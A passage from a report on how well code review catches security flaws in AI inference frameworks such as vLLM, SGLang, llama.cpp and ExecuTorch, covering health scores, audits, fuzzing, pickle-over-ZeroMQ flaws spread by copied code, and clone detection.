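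| SGLang | One owner per protected file, unless bypassed (June 2026) | Must approve, unless bypassed (June 2026) | — | — | — |
| llama.cpp | Code owners (September 2025) | Yes (January 2026) | — | Six targets in OSS-Fuzz (April 2026) | Yes (early 2026) |
| Ollama | Not all changes reviewed (2024–25); current rule — | — | — | — | — |
| MindIE SD | Approver, then branch keeper (June 2026) | — | — | — | — |

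*Potential collaboration on a security audit of vLLM*, a forum thread in which outsiders offered to audit the project, gives the date for vLLM's policy. The thread also mentions a vulnerability management team and says that vLLM, like llama.cpp, wanted more help with security reports. Both projects were looking for people to deal with flaws already reported, so they probably had little expert time left to look for others in new pull requests.

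### What the health scores measure

Automated scores seem to offer an easier way to compare projects. Scorecard gives each of its checks a mark from 0 to 10, then combines the marks using weights that reflect risk:

```text
Overall score = sum of (weight × mark) / sum of weights
```

Each check has a weight of 10 if its risk is critical, 7.5 if high, 5 if medium and 2.5 if low. Code review is rated high risk, while static analysis and fuzzing are rated medium. Excluding one experimental check, there are 18 checks with a total weight of 105. A project that reviewed no code but got full marks on every other check would score 97.5 out of 105, or 9.3 out of 10. If it also had no static analysis or fuzzing, it would still score 8.3.

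OpenSSF (2026) published an overall score of 6.8 for Ollama-TUI, a small third-party project separate from Ollama itself, even though Scorecard found that none of its 19 recent changesets (groups of related commits) had an approval. The lack of approvals may be reasonable for a project with one developer, who has nobody to ask. But someone choosing software by the overall score would not learn from it that a second person hadn't checked the code.

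The individual marks can also mislead. OpenSSF's Scorecard gave an Intel security tool 7 out of 10 for static analysis, although the analysis had run on only 7 of the last 30 commits. The same tool got full marks for fuzzing because Scorecard detected fuzz tests in its code. That kind of check can't distinguish tests that reach most of a program from ones that stop almost immediately, as llama.cpp's model-loading tests do.

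OpenSSF describes Scorecard's checks as heuristics that produce both false alarms and misses, and warns that the total score is not enough to tell what a project is doing. Scorecard is still useful for finding a particular gap, and anyone can run it on a public repository. Yet in June 2026 the public index Ecosyste.ms had no Scorecard result even for vLLM.

The Linux Foundation's health scores cover more than security. Its *Security Checks* lists required code review as one of the security checks, but the overall score doesn't show a project's result on that check. In October 2026, SGLang scored 85 out of 100 and had a "strong" security posture, according to LFX Insights' *SGLang*. vLLM scored five points lower. Kubernetes, a mature system for running software across many machines, scored only 71 in LFX Insights' *Kubernetes*, although its security posture was "solid". Its development pace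 lowered its score.

Maintainers' median response time was one day for SGLang, three for vLLM and 13 for Kubernetes. Contributors would prefer quick responses, but it is less clear whether quick responses are better for security, because they may come from an attentive expert or from someone hurrying through a queue.

Other scoring systems give different results. Snyk's *sglang* gave SGLang 66 out of 100 in June 2026 and flagged security issues. Part of the difference may come from the four months between the two scores, but the organizations that produce them also count different things.

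The Linux Foundation's report that 952 active maintainers have merge rights in vLLM also looks doubtful. If that many people could approve and merge code, it would be a serious risk in itself. But vLLM describes its process for choosing committers as highly selective, with a nomination, a vote and a two-week feedback period for each candidate, and vLLM's *Committers* lists them individually with their specialties. The Linux Foundation's figure probably includes many people who have contributed code but can't merge it.

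### Why an approval is weak evidence of a security check

An approval on GitHub records who accepted a change, but not which lines they read, what they tested or what risks they considered. Scorecard's code-review check counts approvals, so a careful review and a quick glance count equally.

Suppose a GPU specialist approved the worker process from the previous section without asking who else could connect to its port. Scorecard would record the change as approved. If a second GPU specialist also approved it, the change would meet the survey's standard too, but the server would still load pickle data from unknown senders.

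Approval still gives someone else a chance to notice a flaw, and it hinders an attacker who has stolen one account. Xygeni's *Code Review* repeats Scorecard's reasons for checking approval, which include both accidental vulnerabilities and malicious code. A low approval rate is a bad sign because nobody else may have read the changes. A high rate is much less informative, especially where detailed comments are rare, as they were in many of the 25 projects.

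Review comments would be better evidence of whether reviewers think about attackers. They are public on GitHub, so a researcher could take past pull requests that added a network socket or a new file loader and count how often a reviewer asked where the data came from. The count would miss questions that maintainers settled in private chats, and it would take far longer than running Scorecard.

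## What outside auditors and testers find

Searching the published code shows what a project's reviewers missed. A flaw is stronger evidence of thin review if one person finds it in a few days than if specialists need months to find it.

### Nine engineer-weeks on ExecuTorch

The best-documented security review covers ExecuTorch, the PyTorch project's inference framework for phones and other small devices. Like llama.cpp, ExecuTorch uses C++ code to read model files, which may come from strangers, though it isn't a network server. Three consultants from the security company Trail of Bits spent nine engineer-weeks on it in January and February 2026. *PyTorch ExecuTorch Security Assessment* (Cygan, Vandevanter and Dahlgren, 2026) reports 42 findings with security impact: eight of high severity, 14 medium, 19 low and one undetermined.

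The auditors classed 32 of the 42 as failures to validate data, most of it from model files. The most widespread problem was unchecked arithmetic on sizes, which caused the same wraparound as in the earlier example of 33 items of 8 bytes. In one high-severity case, a file could declare an array of 2⁶² numbers of 4 bytes each. The true size is 2⁶⁴ bytes, which a 64-bit number stores as zero. The program checked that zero bytes would fit in the memory it had reserved, then began writing all 2⁶² numbers. Another high-severity flaw was a size check with a reversed inequality. A third was in a Python developer tool, which used `pickle.loads` and an unrestricted `torch.load` on files that might be untrusted.

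These are all old kinds of flaw. ExecuTorch's developers had probably also been warned about this part of the program, since OSV's *PYSEC-2026-333* (2026) describes another memory overflow in model loading, which has a CVE number from 2025.

The project already had a large test suite and some fuzzing. The auditors extended the fuzzing and also ran three static-analysis tools, Semgrep, Cppcheck and CodeQL:

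| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Semgrep with public rules and Trail of Bits' private rules | Nothing |
| Cppcheck | Nothing in ExecuTorch's own code |
| CodeQL | One finding, which fuzzing also produced |
| Extra compiler warnings | One finding, covering hundreds of warnings |
| Five Semgrep rules written during the audit | 26 more instances of flaws already identified |
| Fuzzing | 23 findings |

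Fuzzing produced more than half of the findings, using a test the auditors call "relatively simple". It accounted for 14 of the 19 low-severity findings but only two of the eight high-severity ones. The other six high-severity findings seem to have come mainly from people reading the code, with some help from the custom rules.

Standard static analysis contributed almost nothing. It apparently didn't even flag the unsafe pickle loading, which is an easy pattern to match. Perhaps the auditors ran the standard rules only on the C++ code, though they don't mention such a limit. Custom rules were much more useful. The auditors had to understand a flaw first, but they could then write a Semgrep rule for it and find the same mistake elsewhere in minutes.

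The auditors couldn't read all of ExecuTorch's code in nine engineer-weeks. They looked closely at only four of the components that connect it to particular hardware, and left out at least six others, including those for Apple, Qualcomm and Samsung devices. They also left out the Android and iOS layers, and they searched the mathematical routines for dangerous patterns without checking each one. They were "convinced that additional high-severity issues remain undiscovered", and advised developers not to load untrusted models with the library until its checks improved substantially. By June 2026, ExecuTorch's developers had resolved 37 of the findings and partly resolved three more.

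### The offer to vLLM

In September 2025, the founder of OSTIF offered vLLM a free audit on the project's public forum. A maintainer was open to the idea but replied that vLLM most needed "people who want to help out addressing the issues", according to *Potential collaboration on a security audit of vLLM*. OSTIF then offered to help fix the existing backlog and any new issues the audit found.

The maintainer's priority was reasonable, because an audit adds repairs for people who may already be behind, but the audit went ahead. The security company X41 D-Sec carried it out, OSTIF managed it and Alpha-Omega paid for it, according to OSTIF's *BADHOST* (2026). The auditors found the flaw behind vLLM's authentication bypass on January 27, 2026, according to HackingPassion's timeline. vLLM used a request's path to decide whether the request needed a key. It got that path from Starlette, which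 rebuilt it partly from text the client sent. The code that checked for a key could therefore use a different path from the code that handled the request.

A senior X41 employee found the bypass by manual analysis. X41 then published Semgrep and CodeQL rules to help other projects find the same mistake, as the ExecuTorch auditors had done for their findings. Because the cause lay partly outside vLLM's code, the bypass is weaker evidence of poor review at vLLM than an open pickle socket is.

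OSTIF doesn't seem to have published the full audit report. Without it, outsiders can't tell how many weeks X41 spent, which parts of vLLM it covered or what else it found. One published flaw isn't enough to compare vLLM with ExecuTorch, and the lack of others doesn't mean the rest of the code was free of flaws.

### Testing overlapping requests with GRIEF

Zhao and colleagues looked for flaws that occur only when several users' requests overlap, which a person reading the code would struggle to foresee. Their fuzzer, GRIEF, uses a trace as its input. This is a list of events with a time for each, such as sending a request, canceling one or dropping the connection. The fuzzer works in a loop:

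1. It runs a trace against a live server and records delays, errors, memory use and, where possible, what happens in the KV cache.
2. It keeps the traces that put the server under unusual pressure or produce odd behavior.
3. It changes those traces by moving events in time, adding or removing them, or joining parts of two traces.
4. It replays suspicious traces under controlled conditions to see whether the problem is real.

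The fourth step is difficult because a language model can give different answers to the same question without any fault in the server. GRIEF keeps the wording of the request fixed, turns off random sampling and compares the two answers up to the first token that differs. It then asks how strongly the model preferred the new token during the replay:

```text
gap = log(probability of new token) − log(probability of original token)
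```

Suppose the new token has a probability of 50% and the original has 48%. The gap is only about 0.04, so a tiny numerical difference could have tipped the choice, and GRIEF dismisses the case. If the probabilities are 90% and 0.1%, the gap is 6.8. The original answer then makes little sense for that prompt, and GRIEF treats it as evidence of a fault. It does the same if the original token isn't among the model's top few candidates. (These numbers are invented, but the rule is GRIEF's.)

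Zhao and colleagues ran the fuzzer for eight hours each on vLLM and SGLang, using a very small model so that tests would run quickly. They report 15 potential vulnerabilities, two of which have CVEs, but their summary table adds up to only 13: seven cases of corrupted state or broken isolation, four severe slowdowns and two crashes. The breakdown of confirmed cases does add up to the reported 10, so that is the safer number to use.

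Fuzzing took about two minutes to find one of the crashes, which affected SGLang when it served several adapters at once. Every request in the trace was valid, but a particular overlap between requests left the scheduler with the wrong list of loaded adapters, and the server process stopped. The crash came some time after the requests that caused it, so the log just before the crash showed mostly normal activity.

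The search took only eight hours of computer time, but the developers would have had to build GRIEF first. Now that the tool exists, they will have less excuse for missing the same kind of flaw.

### How cached state crosses between requests

The most worrying of these flaws, CVE-2026-7141, corrupted other users' answers. A framework can save work by reusing parts of the KV cache from an earlier request, for example when two prompts begin with the same text. This is safe only if the saved part contains exactly what the new request would have computed. Here, certain overlapping requests made the server reuse stale state, so the model continued from intermediate results that didn't belong to the prompt.

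To measure the effect, Zhao and colleagues gave a larger model school math problems with known answers. They ran each problem alone, alongside an ordinary request, and alongside a request that triggered the flaw, 10 times each. One problem involved adding 24, 48 and 15 baby outfits. The model correctly answered 87 when the problem ran alone. Alongside the triggering request, it left out the 24 and answered 63 in all 10 trials. The wrong answer was fluent, and the server reported no error.

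An attacker could use the flaw to spoil another user's answer but, on the paper's evidence, couldn't read that user's prompt or choose the false answer. When the researchers replaced the text of the triggering request with two quite different texts, the corrupted answers stayed bit-for-bit identical. The 63 also came entirely from numbers in the victim's own question. These results don't really support describing the flaw as a leak of one user's data to another, although that is often the easiest description and the paper itself refers at one point to a wrong value "copied from another request".

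vLLM has had a real leak between users too. GitLab's *Advisories for Pypi/Vllm package* describes an integer overflow in a GPU routine that could give the last user in a batch part or all of the first user's answer. A reviewer would have needed to know about batching to foresee that consequence, but the underlying mistake was the same sort of unchecked arithmetic that the auditors kept finding in ExecuTorch.

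### Reading llama.cpp for lifetime errors

Tokarev and Itach of the security company Cyera focused on three parts of llama.cpp: where Android apps call its C++ code, where its web server loads and unloads models, and where it reads the descriptions in model files. They obtained ten CVEs in 2026. The two most serious flaws, both in the server, scored 9.2 under CVSS 4.0 and 8.1 under CVSS 3.1.

Both were use-after-free errors, in which one part of a program releases memory that another part is still using. The server has an optional setting that unloads the model after a period without requests. The server could receive a request, check that the model was loaded and begin processing a long message. If the idle period ran out at that moment, the server unloaded the model but kept processing the message, using a vocabulary whose memory had already been released.

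Tokarev and Itach found this by reading the code. They worked out the normal order of events on one thread (a sequence of work that can run alongside others), then put two threads side by side and asked what would happen if one released memory at each point. Someone reviewing the unloading feature in December 2025 could have asked the same question, but would have needed to look beyond the changed lines. The six fuzz targets described earlier don't reach the web server.

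Although the flaw is rated 9.2, it can be triggered remotely only if the operator has turned on the idle setting. The researchers controlled an address that the server read from, but did not run code on the server. They did run code through a similar flaw in an older Android sample, which many app developers had copied.

Cyera doesn't say how many hours it spent finding the ten flaws, so its rate of discovery is unknown. It says llama.cpp's maintainers closed several reports without a fix, and that five of the ten flaws remained in the version it checked on June 1, 2026. Some closures may have been reasonable. The maintainers closed the Android reports the day they arrived, but they had replaced the relevant code three weeks earlier.

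### Whether ordinary static analysis would have been enough

In August 2025, the security companies Trail of Bits and Wiz each published findings in NVIDIA's Triton server. Trail of Bits' *2025 Year in Review* describes two memory-corruption flaws that an attacker could reach remotely, both found by an engineer in their first month at the company. These were serious flaws of an old kind, found quickly by one person in a network server from one of the world's richest companies. This is a worse sign for earlier review than most of the ExecuTorch findings, which require someone to load a malicious file.

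That summary omits how the engineer found the flaws, so it's unclear whether a standard static-analysis tool would have flagged them. The evidence from the other searches mostly counts against such tools. Off-the-shelf rules produced one of the 42 ExecuTorch findings. People found the vLLM bypass and the llama.cpp server flaws by reading the code, and GRIEF's discoveries depended on running the server.

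Static analysis still has some use here. Security companies have little reason to write about flaws that anyone could find with a free tool, so published research probably makes such flaws look rarer than they are. But a clean result from a standard scanner is very weak evidence that a project calculates sizes correctly or handles overlapping requests safely.

### Comparison with audits outside AI

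Auditors nearly always find something, so 42 findings mean little without a comparison. OSTIF also manages audits for the Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF), which hosts Kubernetes and other software for running large computer systems. The table sets eight of those audits, as listed in OSTIF's *CNCF Managed Audit Program Report 2025* (2025), beside the one of ExecuTorch:

| Project | Findings with security impact | Rated high |
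|---|---|---|
| Istio (one component) | 3 | 0 |
| Linkerd | 6 | 1 |
| Karmada | 6 | 1 |
| NATS | 10 | 0 |
| Volcano | 10 | 1 |
| Notary (two new features) | 11 | 0 |
| Backstage | 11 | 3 |
| KubeVirt | 15 | 1 |
| ExecuTorch | 42 | 8 |

ExecuTorch had an unusually large number of findings, including more high-severity findings than the other eight projects combined. Its mix of severities was fairly ordinary, with 19% of its findings rated high. In the CNCF audits, critical and high-severity findings together made up 12% of the total in 2025 and 24% over the five years from 2021.

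Several things besides poor review could explain part of the gap. The CNCF report doesn't give the length of each audit, and some audits covered much less code. Different companies also rate severity differently. The biggest difference is probably the programming language. Most of the CNCF projects use memory-safe languages such as Go and Rust, and Cygan and colleagues think such a language would have mitigated most of what they found in ExecuTorch. C++ has advantages for small devices, but a team that chooses it has to do more checking, and ExecuTorch's developers evidently hadn't done enough.

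CNCF projects also have a reason to prepare for an audit, because a successful one, with the problems fixed, is an important step towards "graduated" status, the foundation's highest level. Developers who know an audit is coming will probably look for flaws that are easy to find beforehand.

The comparison is less useful for vLLM and SGLang, which are mainly Python and have no published audit as detailed as ExecuTorch's. For those two, the type of flaw is more informative than the count. GRIEF's timing failures are excusable under the test set out earlier, and the vLLM bypass is a borderline case. The findings in ExecuTorch, llama.cpp and Triton are mostly types that C++ programmers have known about for decades, and Tokarev and Itach call theirs "familiar bug classes". The llama.cpp server flaws were harder to spot than a missing size check because they depended on timing, but checking when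 memory is released is a normal part of reviewing C++.

### Who pays, and for how much of the code

Alpha-Omega funded the vLLM audit and the survey of 25 AI projects. According to OSTIF, it also supported the ExecuTorch audit. Amazon Web Services helped pay to warn other projects about the Starlette flaw. The published accounts contain no mention of payment by the frameworks' own developers.

An audit isn't especially expensive by AI industry standards. In 2025, the CNCF invested more than $500,000 in audits and had 13 completed or under way, which works out to roughly $40,000 each. Ollama's company raised $65 million in 2026 and could afford many audits at that price, as could NVIDIA. A volunteer project like llama.cpp has a better excuse for not paying for one, although Hugging Face now backs its core team.

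Skilled people may be scarcer than money. OSTIF has a team of four, who hire outside companies to do the audits. Woeste (2026), who works there, reports that OSTIF had five audits or similar projects under way in mid-2026, across all kinds of open-source software. Woeste also describes maintainers struggling with how fast AI now produces reports of flaws. Trail of Bits and OpenAI have a joint project that uses OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, to look for bugs in important open-source software. If such projects succeed, finding flaws will become cheaper, and the shortage of people to fix them, which vLLM's maintainer described, will matter even more.

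University researchers and companies like Cyera choose their own targets, often with a publication or conference talk in mind. Many bug-bounty reports are of little use but still take time to review. Of the five reports from late March 2026 with a visible outcome on huntr's bounty page *vllm-project / vllm*, three were "not applicable" and two were duplicates, though this is a tiny sample.

None of these searches covered a whole framework. The ExecuTorch auditors left out several large components, Cyera chose three parts of llama.cpp, and GRIEF tested only some of the ways to run vLLM and SGLang. The code also changes quickly after an audit. The advisory for the vLLM bypass, reproduced in CIRCL's *GHSA-94F4-HR76-P5J6* (2026), cites version 0.14.0, presumably the one X41 examined. Zhao and colleagues tested versions 0.18.0 and 0.19.0, which still contained the bypass.

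## How copied code carries flaws past review

An audit of vLLM doesn't protect other projects that have copied vLLM's code. Developers of inference frameworks often borrow from one another because they are solving similar problems and open-source licenses allow it. In November 2025, Oligo Security reported that it had found unsafe pickle loading over ZeroMQ in six frameworks, and that copying had helped spread it. The company named the pattern ShadowMQ.

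Copying explains some of these cases, but probably not all of them. During review, a team can trace a copied file to its source and look up problems found there since, but it has no source to check if it made the same mistake independently.

### The six projects

Oligo Security reported the Llama Stack flaw to Meta on September 29, 2024, and Meta released a fix 11 days later. The researchers then searched other frameworks and kept finding pickle behind ZeroMQ sockets:

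| Project | CVE | Date | Response | Latest known state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Stack (Meta) | CVE-2024-50050 | October 2024 | Replaced pickle with JSON in version 0.0.41 | Fixed |
| vLLM | CVE-2025-30165 | May 2025 | Left the old engine unfixed, having already turned it off by default | Not listed as affected from version 0.10.0, but similar code remained in June 2026 |
| TensorRT-LLM (NVIDIA) | CVE-2025-23254 | May 2025 | Added HMAC in version 0.18.2 | Fixed |
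| Max Server (Modular) | CVE-2025-60455 | June 2025 | Replaced pickle with msgpack, a compact data format | Fixed |
| SGLang | None in the ShadowMQ report | November 2025 | Incomplete fixes | More pickle flaws in 2026 |
| Sarathi-Serve (Microsoft) | None in the ShadowMQ report | November 2025 | None | Unpatched in November 2025 |

vLLM's maintainers "decided not to fix" the flaw in its V0 engine, according to NVD's *CVE-2025-30165 Detail*. V0 had been off by default since version 0.8.0, before they published the advisory, but anyone who turned it back on still had the flaw. Oligo Security's timeline counts the flaw as fixed because a new engine, V1, had replaced V0 as the default.

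SGLang's maintainers acknowledged Oligo Security's analysis and made fixes, but CERT/CC later described another SGLang socket that passed incoming messages to `pickle.loads`. Fewer companies probably depend on Sarathi-Serve because it is a research framework. But its flaw had no CVE, so users were unlikely to hear about it unless they read Oligo Security's report.

### Which projects copied the flaw

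The evidence is strongest for SGLang. Oligo Security found that SGLang's vulnerable file begins with "Adapted from vLLM" and loads pickle data the same way vLLM does.

SGLang's developers found another apparent copy in May 2025. A contributor, chunyuan-w (2025), in *[CPU] fix all_reduce and all_gather*, reported that a file called `parallel_state.py` crashed on ordinary processors because it tried to import an Intel package that SGLang doesn't require. The contributor guessed that the code was "directly ported from vllm". vLLM's file of the same name sets up the message queue where Oligo Security found the pickle flaw.

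The evidence for Modular is weaker. Oligo Security reports that Max Server borrowed logic from both vLLM and SGLang, but doesn't name a file or quote a header. If that is right, some of vLLM's code may have reached Modular through SGLang.

For TensorRT-LLM, Sarathi-Serve and Llama Stack, the report shows only that the code was similar, which is weak evidence of copying because the pattern is so short. PyZMQ's `recv_pyobj()`, which receives a message and unpickles it, had been available for about eight years when Oligo Security wrote up the Llama Stack flaw. Two programmers could easily have chosen it independently.

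Meta's flaw probably wasn't the source of the whole group, although The Hacker News called it the "root cause". Oligo Security doesn't make that claim in its report, and the history of vLLM's code points against it. The vLLM developer youkaichao (2024) merged the original version of the message queue, for processes sharing memory, on June 21, 2024, before Meta introduced Llama Stack in July.

Differences in the code suggest that vLLM didn't copy the flaw from Meta's Llama Stack. Llama Stack called `recv_pyobj()`, while vLLM received the bytes in one step and passed them to `pickle.loads` in another, as its code still did in June 2026. Someone working from Meta's code would have had little reason to turn one call into two. The dates alone don't settle the question, because vLLM added the ZeroMQ connection between machines in a later pull request. The connection first appeared in version 0.5.2,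 according to OSV's *GHSA-9f8f-2vmf-885j* (2025), and that could have been around the time of Llama Stack's launch. Oligo Security found Meta's flaw first, but that doesn't show that Meta's developers wrote theirs first.

### Who could reach vLLM's socket

CVE-2025-30165 affected one kind of deployment: the V0 engine with tensor parallelism across several machines. Tensor parallelism splits the arithmetic in each layer of a model between GPUs. The machines communicated as follows:

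1. The primary machine opened a ZeroMQ socket for broadcasting.
2. Each secondary machine opened a receiving socket and connected it to the primary.
3. The primary broadcast a pickled description of the data for the next step. The large arrays themselves traveled separately, through PyTorch Distributed.
4. Each secondary machine loaded the pickle.

The last step is the dangerous one, and it happened on machines that had no listening port for these messages. A stranger who connected to the primary's socket could receive broadcasts but could not send any to the other machines.

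That socket still had a flaw of its own, because until vLLM 0.8.5 it accepted connections on every network interface. According to OSV, strangers could listen to vLLM's internal messages, though the maintainers thought these were of no use to an attacker. Strangers could also connect many times without reading any data, which might slow the server down or block it.

An attacker had to control the primary machine or impersonate it to run code on the secondary machines. vLLM's advisory gives ARP cache poisoning, which makes machines on a local network send their traffic to the wrong place, as an example of impersonation. The maintainers described the flaw as an "escalation point", meaning an attacker who already controlled one machine could use the flaw to take over the rest. They didn't expect many people to use this kind of deployment, considered a fix "fairly invasive", and told users to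 keep such clusters on a secure network.

Oligo Security called the same flaw critical. The maintainers were more accurate about who could exploit it, because Llama Stack's socket accepted pickles from anyone who could reach it and vLLM's did not. The vLLM flaw is therefore weaker evidence of poor review by the test set out earlier. It was still serious for anyone who ran such a cluster, since one compromised machine could lead to the compromise of all the others.

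Someone else had already reported a flaw in this code. CVE-2024-11041, published in March 2025, describes pickle loading in vLLM's `MessageQueue.dequeue()`, and GitLab's *CVE-2024-11041* (2025) links it to the file that held Oligo Security's flaw. The report came through the bug-bounty site huntr, and its CVE number dates from November 2024, according to GCVE (2025). CVE-2024-11041 scored 9.8, against 8.0 for the later CVE. The higher score is based on the assumption that anyone on the network can send a message to the queue, which is hard to reconcile with the direction of the connection.

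vLLM's maintainers openly dispute a third pickle report, also scored at 9.8. Their note, reproduced in Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-53637 · Pypi · Vllm* (2026), argues that vLLM doesn't use the function as the report describes, and that the danger arises only if someone exposes these internal APIs to a network. This is a reasonable defense of vLLM, but not much comfort to anyone who copies the function, because another framework might use it in exactly that way.

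The maintainers' claim that V1 is unaffected may also be out of date. In June 2026, vLLM's message queue still loaded pickles from a remote machine, though the broadcasting socket now used one chosen address instead of every interface. In March, jianzs (2026) corrected the order in which V1 set up message queues for groups spanning several machines. V1 therefore seems to use the queue between machines too, so the escalation risk the maintainers described for V0 may apply to V1.

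### Why reviewers trust copied code

Reviewers can miss flaws in a file copied from vLLM because they have some reason to trust it. Experts wrote the code and it already runs on a great many GPUs, so checking several hundred lines again can seem like a waste of time. But heavy use mainly shows that code works, not that it is secure, and the original review may have been less thorough than the copier assumes.

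In the pull request for vLLM's message queue, for example, one reviewer, rkooo567, still saw possible edge cases but thought they might come from misunderstanding the mechanism, and wrote, "So I unblock the PR for now." The author suggested settling the remaining comments offline. The review wasn't careless. At least one of the reviewer's questions was about the order of reads from shared memory, which is hard to get right, and the connection between machines didn't exist yet. But someone who copied the file later would have seen only finished, working code. They could have found the reviewer's doubts in the old pull request, but not how the two developers resolved them.

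SGLang's crash suggests that nobody had run part of the copied code on an ordinary processor, since it would have failed immediately. A missing package is much easier to notice than an unsafe assumption about who can connect to a socket. When chunyuan-w proposed a repair, reviewers asked sensible questions about its speed and a technical setting, and an automated reviewer pointed out code that could never run, but nobody in the main discussion asked what else had been copied from vLLM.

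Copying also separates code from the conditions that made it acceptable. vLLM's advice to use a secure network is in its documentation and advisories, not in the files that other projects copy. The new project may open the socket in more situations or turn the feature on by default. A reviewer who compares the copy with the original will find no difference, even though the risk has changed.

### Why warnings and fixes don't reach the copies

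Many projects use a dependency scanner, which reads the list of packages a program installs and compares their names and versions with published advisories. The scanner can report vLLM's published flaws if a framework installs vLLM as a package, but not if a developer has pasted one of vLLM's files into the framework, because vLLM then isn't on the list.

In mid-2025, SGLang was removing its dependence on the vLLM package. One change updated several mathematical routines and, according to its title, removed a "vllm dependency". Dropping a large package from another project can avoid that project's bugs and delays, but a team that replaces the package with copied code loses the automatic warnings that came with it.

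Those warnings can be wrong even for vLLM's own users. OSV's *GHSA-5vqr-wprc-cpp7* (2025), the record for CVE-2024-11041, lists every version from 0.0.1, which predates the message queue, through 0.6.2 as affected, and none after it. Oligo Security's CVE for the same file covers versions 0.5.2 to 0.9.2, including 22 releases missing from the earlier record. Most likely, the first finder tested 0.6.2 and nobody worked out the real range. A scanner using only the earlier record would not have flagged any of those 22 releases.

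Fixes have to reach each copy separately too. In *Why Not Fix It Once and for All?*, Qi, Li and Wang (2026) examined 1,646 open-source flaws that took more than one patch to fix. For 830 of them, at least some of the patches were for different branches (parallel versions of a project) or different projects. In one case, maintainers fixed version 5 of their software and then had to adapt the fix for version 4, which kept in one file the code that version 5 split between two. They controlled both versions and knew about the flaw in each. When another organization has copied the code, its maintainers may not know that their copy is vulnerable, and that copy may have changed much more.

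The figure of 830 counts both branches and separate projects, so it doesn't measure copying between frameworks alone. It also leaves out copies that nobody noticed, which are more dangerous.

A project that notices a flaw in code it copied can still copy a bad patch. Qi and colleagues found that an earlier patch had failed to remove the flaw completely in 641 of the 1,646 cases, and that a patch had introduced a new bug in 119. In nearly a third of the cases, more than a day passed between consecutive patches, so a team that took the first patch and didn't check for later ones could have been left with an incomplete fix.

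vLLM protected most of its users from CVE-2025-30165 by moving them to another engine. That did not protect SGLang's adapted file, and it left SGLang with no repair to copy.

### Coding assistants as another route

Developers can now reproduce another project's mistakes without opening its repository. Oligo Security argues that code-generation tools such as ChatGPT tend to repeat common examples, safe or not, because these reflect how people use a library. This is plausible for `recv_pyobj()`, which was available for years before PyZMQ strengthened its warnings.

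However, Oligo Security gave no measurement for this claim, and coding tools have changed a lot since it made the claim in November 2025. A direct test would take fairly little work. Researchers could ask several current assistants to send Python objects between two machines, repeat the request with different wording, and count how often the resulting code loads an unauthenticated pickle. They should also test the assistants in a codebase that already uses pickle, because an assistant that avoids pickle in a new program might still use it to match the surrounding code.

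Code from an AI assistant is harder to trace than a pasted file. It has no "Adapted from" header, and it may combine patterns from many projects, so maintainers have no single source whose security advisories they could follow. vLLM requires contributors to review every AI-written line, but this helps only if the contributor recognizes unsafe code.

### Recording origins and watching the source

The simplest remedy is to keep a record of every copied file. The name of the source project is a start, but a maintainer who wants to check an advisory later also needs:

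- the path of the original file and the exact commit it came from
- the changes made since
- the conditions the original relied on, such as a private network
- the person or team responsible for following the source

Some of this can go in a comment at the top of the file. A project can also list copied files in its software bill of materials, an inventory of a program's components, so that people who never read the source code can see that they are there.

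SGLang's header shows that recording where code came from isn't enough if nobody acts on the record. The March 2025 advisory named vLLM's vulnerable function and included the file in its references. Anyone maintaining SGLang's adapted version could have checked it then, nearly eight months before Oligo Security reported that the fixes were still incomplete. However, the advisory gave the wrong version range, so a team that had copied the file from version 0.6.4 might have read it and concluded that its code was safe. Someone therefore has to compare the code itself, not just the version numbers.

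Advisories can also arrive very late. *Detecting Protracted Vulnerabilities in Open Source Projects* (Sridharkumar, Al Hajj Ibrahim et al., 2026) examined 94 flaws whose earliest traces on GitHub were at least a year older than their public disclosure. Only 15% of the flaws the study started with met that condition. Among the 94, the median time to a patch was nine days, but the median time to disclosure was 619. In these cases, a project that relied on advisories could have kept a vulnerable copy long after the source had published a repair.

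Watching the source's commits as well would shorten that delay. Most teams couldn't follow all of vLLM's changes, given how many it merges each month, but they could follow the history of a few copied files. They would still have to recognize security fixes, which developers sometimes don't label. In six of the 94 cases, a patch was available before anyone had reported the flaw, and public disclosure came an average of 756 days after the patch.

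Frameworks could also move shared code into a common library. A fix would then reach every project that updated the library, and scanners would recognize the library by name. But the projects would have to agree on an interface, when each wants to tune its communication code for speed. A common library seems more realistic for stable pieces, such as a safe way to send messages between machines, than for a scheduler that developers change every week.

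### How far clone detection would help

Clone detection is an automatic search for copied code, and it can find copies that nobody recorded. A typical tool works roughly like this:

1. It removes comments and spacing from a piece of known vulnerable code, and sometimes replaces variable names with a standard symbol.
2. It splits the result into functions or short runs of lines and computes a fingerprint of each.
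3. It looks for the same or similar fingerprints in other projects.
4. If a fix exists, it checks whether each match still looks like the old code or already contains the repair.

Exact fingerprints are quick to compare and produce few accidental matches, but a small edit to the copied code can prevent a match. Looser matching tolerates edits but produces more false alarms. Neither method shows whether an attacker can reach the copied code.

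In the ShadowMQ cases, a search for the vulnerable part of vLLM's file would probably find SGLang's version, because Oligo Security describes the pickle loading as exactly the same. It might find Modular's, depending on how much the developers had changed. It would very likely miss Llama Stack, whose single call to `recv_pyobj()` looks nothing like vLLM's code. Step 4 would also be a problem, because vLLM's maintainers never repaired the old engine, so there is no fixed version to compare with. Clone detection has to start from a known flaw, so it couldn't have protected vLLM itself.

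There doesn't seem to be a published test of clone detection on inference frameworks, so its success rate on them is unknown. Sridharkumar and colleagues tested existing vulnerability detectors on 2,402 long-delayed flaws in open-source software, and together the tools found 1,059, or 44%. But those tools looked for general signs of a flaw in code, commit messages and discussions. Clone detection is an easier task because it only checks whether code matches a known bad example, so the 44% shouldn't be taken as an estimate of its success rate.

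The same study improved on those results with a tool that combined several kinds of evidence, including discussions and code changes. The tool could work well on the original project but less well on a copy, because bug reports and discussions of a flaw usually stay in the repository where people found it. Clone detectors don't have this limitation because they don't need any discussion of the copy.

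Testing the tool on the frameworks themselves would be straightforward. Researchers could take the vulnerable files from published vLLM advisories, search the other frameworks for matches, and check by hand which matches were real copies, which still contained the flaw, and which an attacker could reach. They should also look for copies the tool missed, starting with files whose headers name another project. Otherwise, they would learn how many of the tool's warnings were right but not how many flawed copies it missed.

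## How fast releases and new features outrun review

When developers write code from scratch for a new feature, there are no earlier advisories to check, so review before merging is often the only chance to catch a flaw before users install it. vLLM and SGLang both add a lot of this code. The usual explanation for their flaws, that reviewers can't keep up, is plausible but has less evidence behind it than one might expect.

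### Changes, releases and reviewers

vLLM's two-week release schedule dates from November 2025, according to Luu. The release notes, such as those of vLLM (2026) for version 0.22.0, give the size of each one:

| Release | Commits | Contributors | New contributors |
|---|---|---|---|
| vLLM 0.20.0 | 752 | 320 | 123 |
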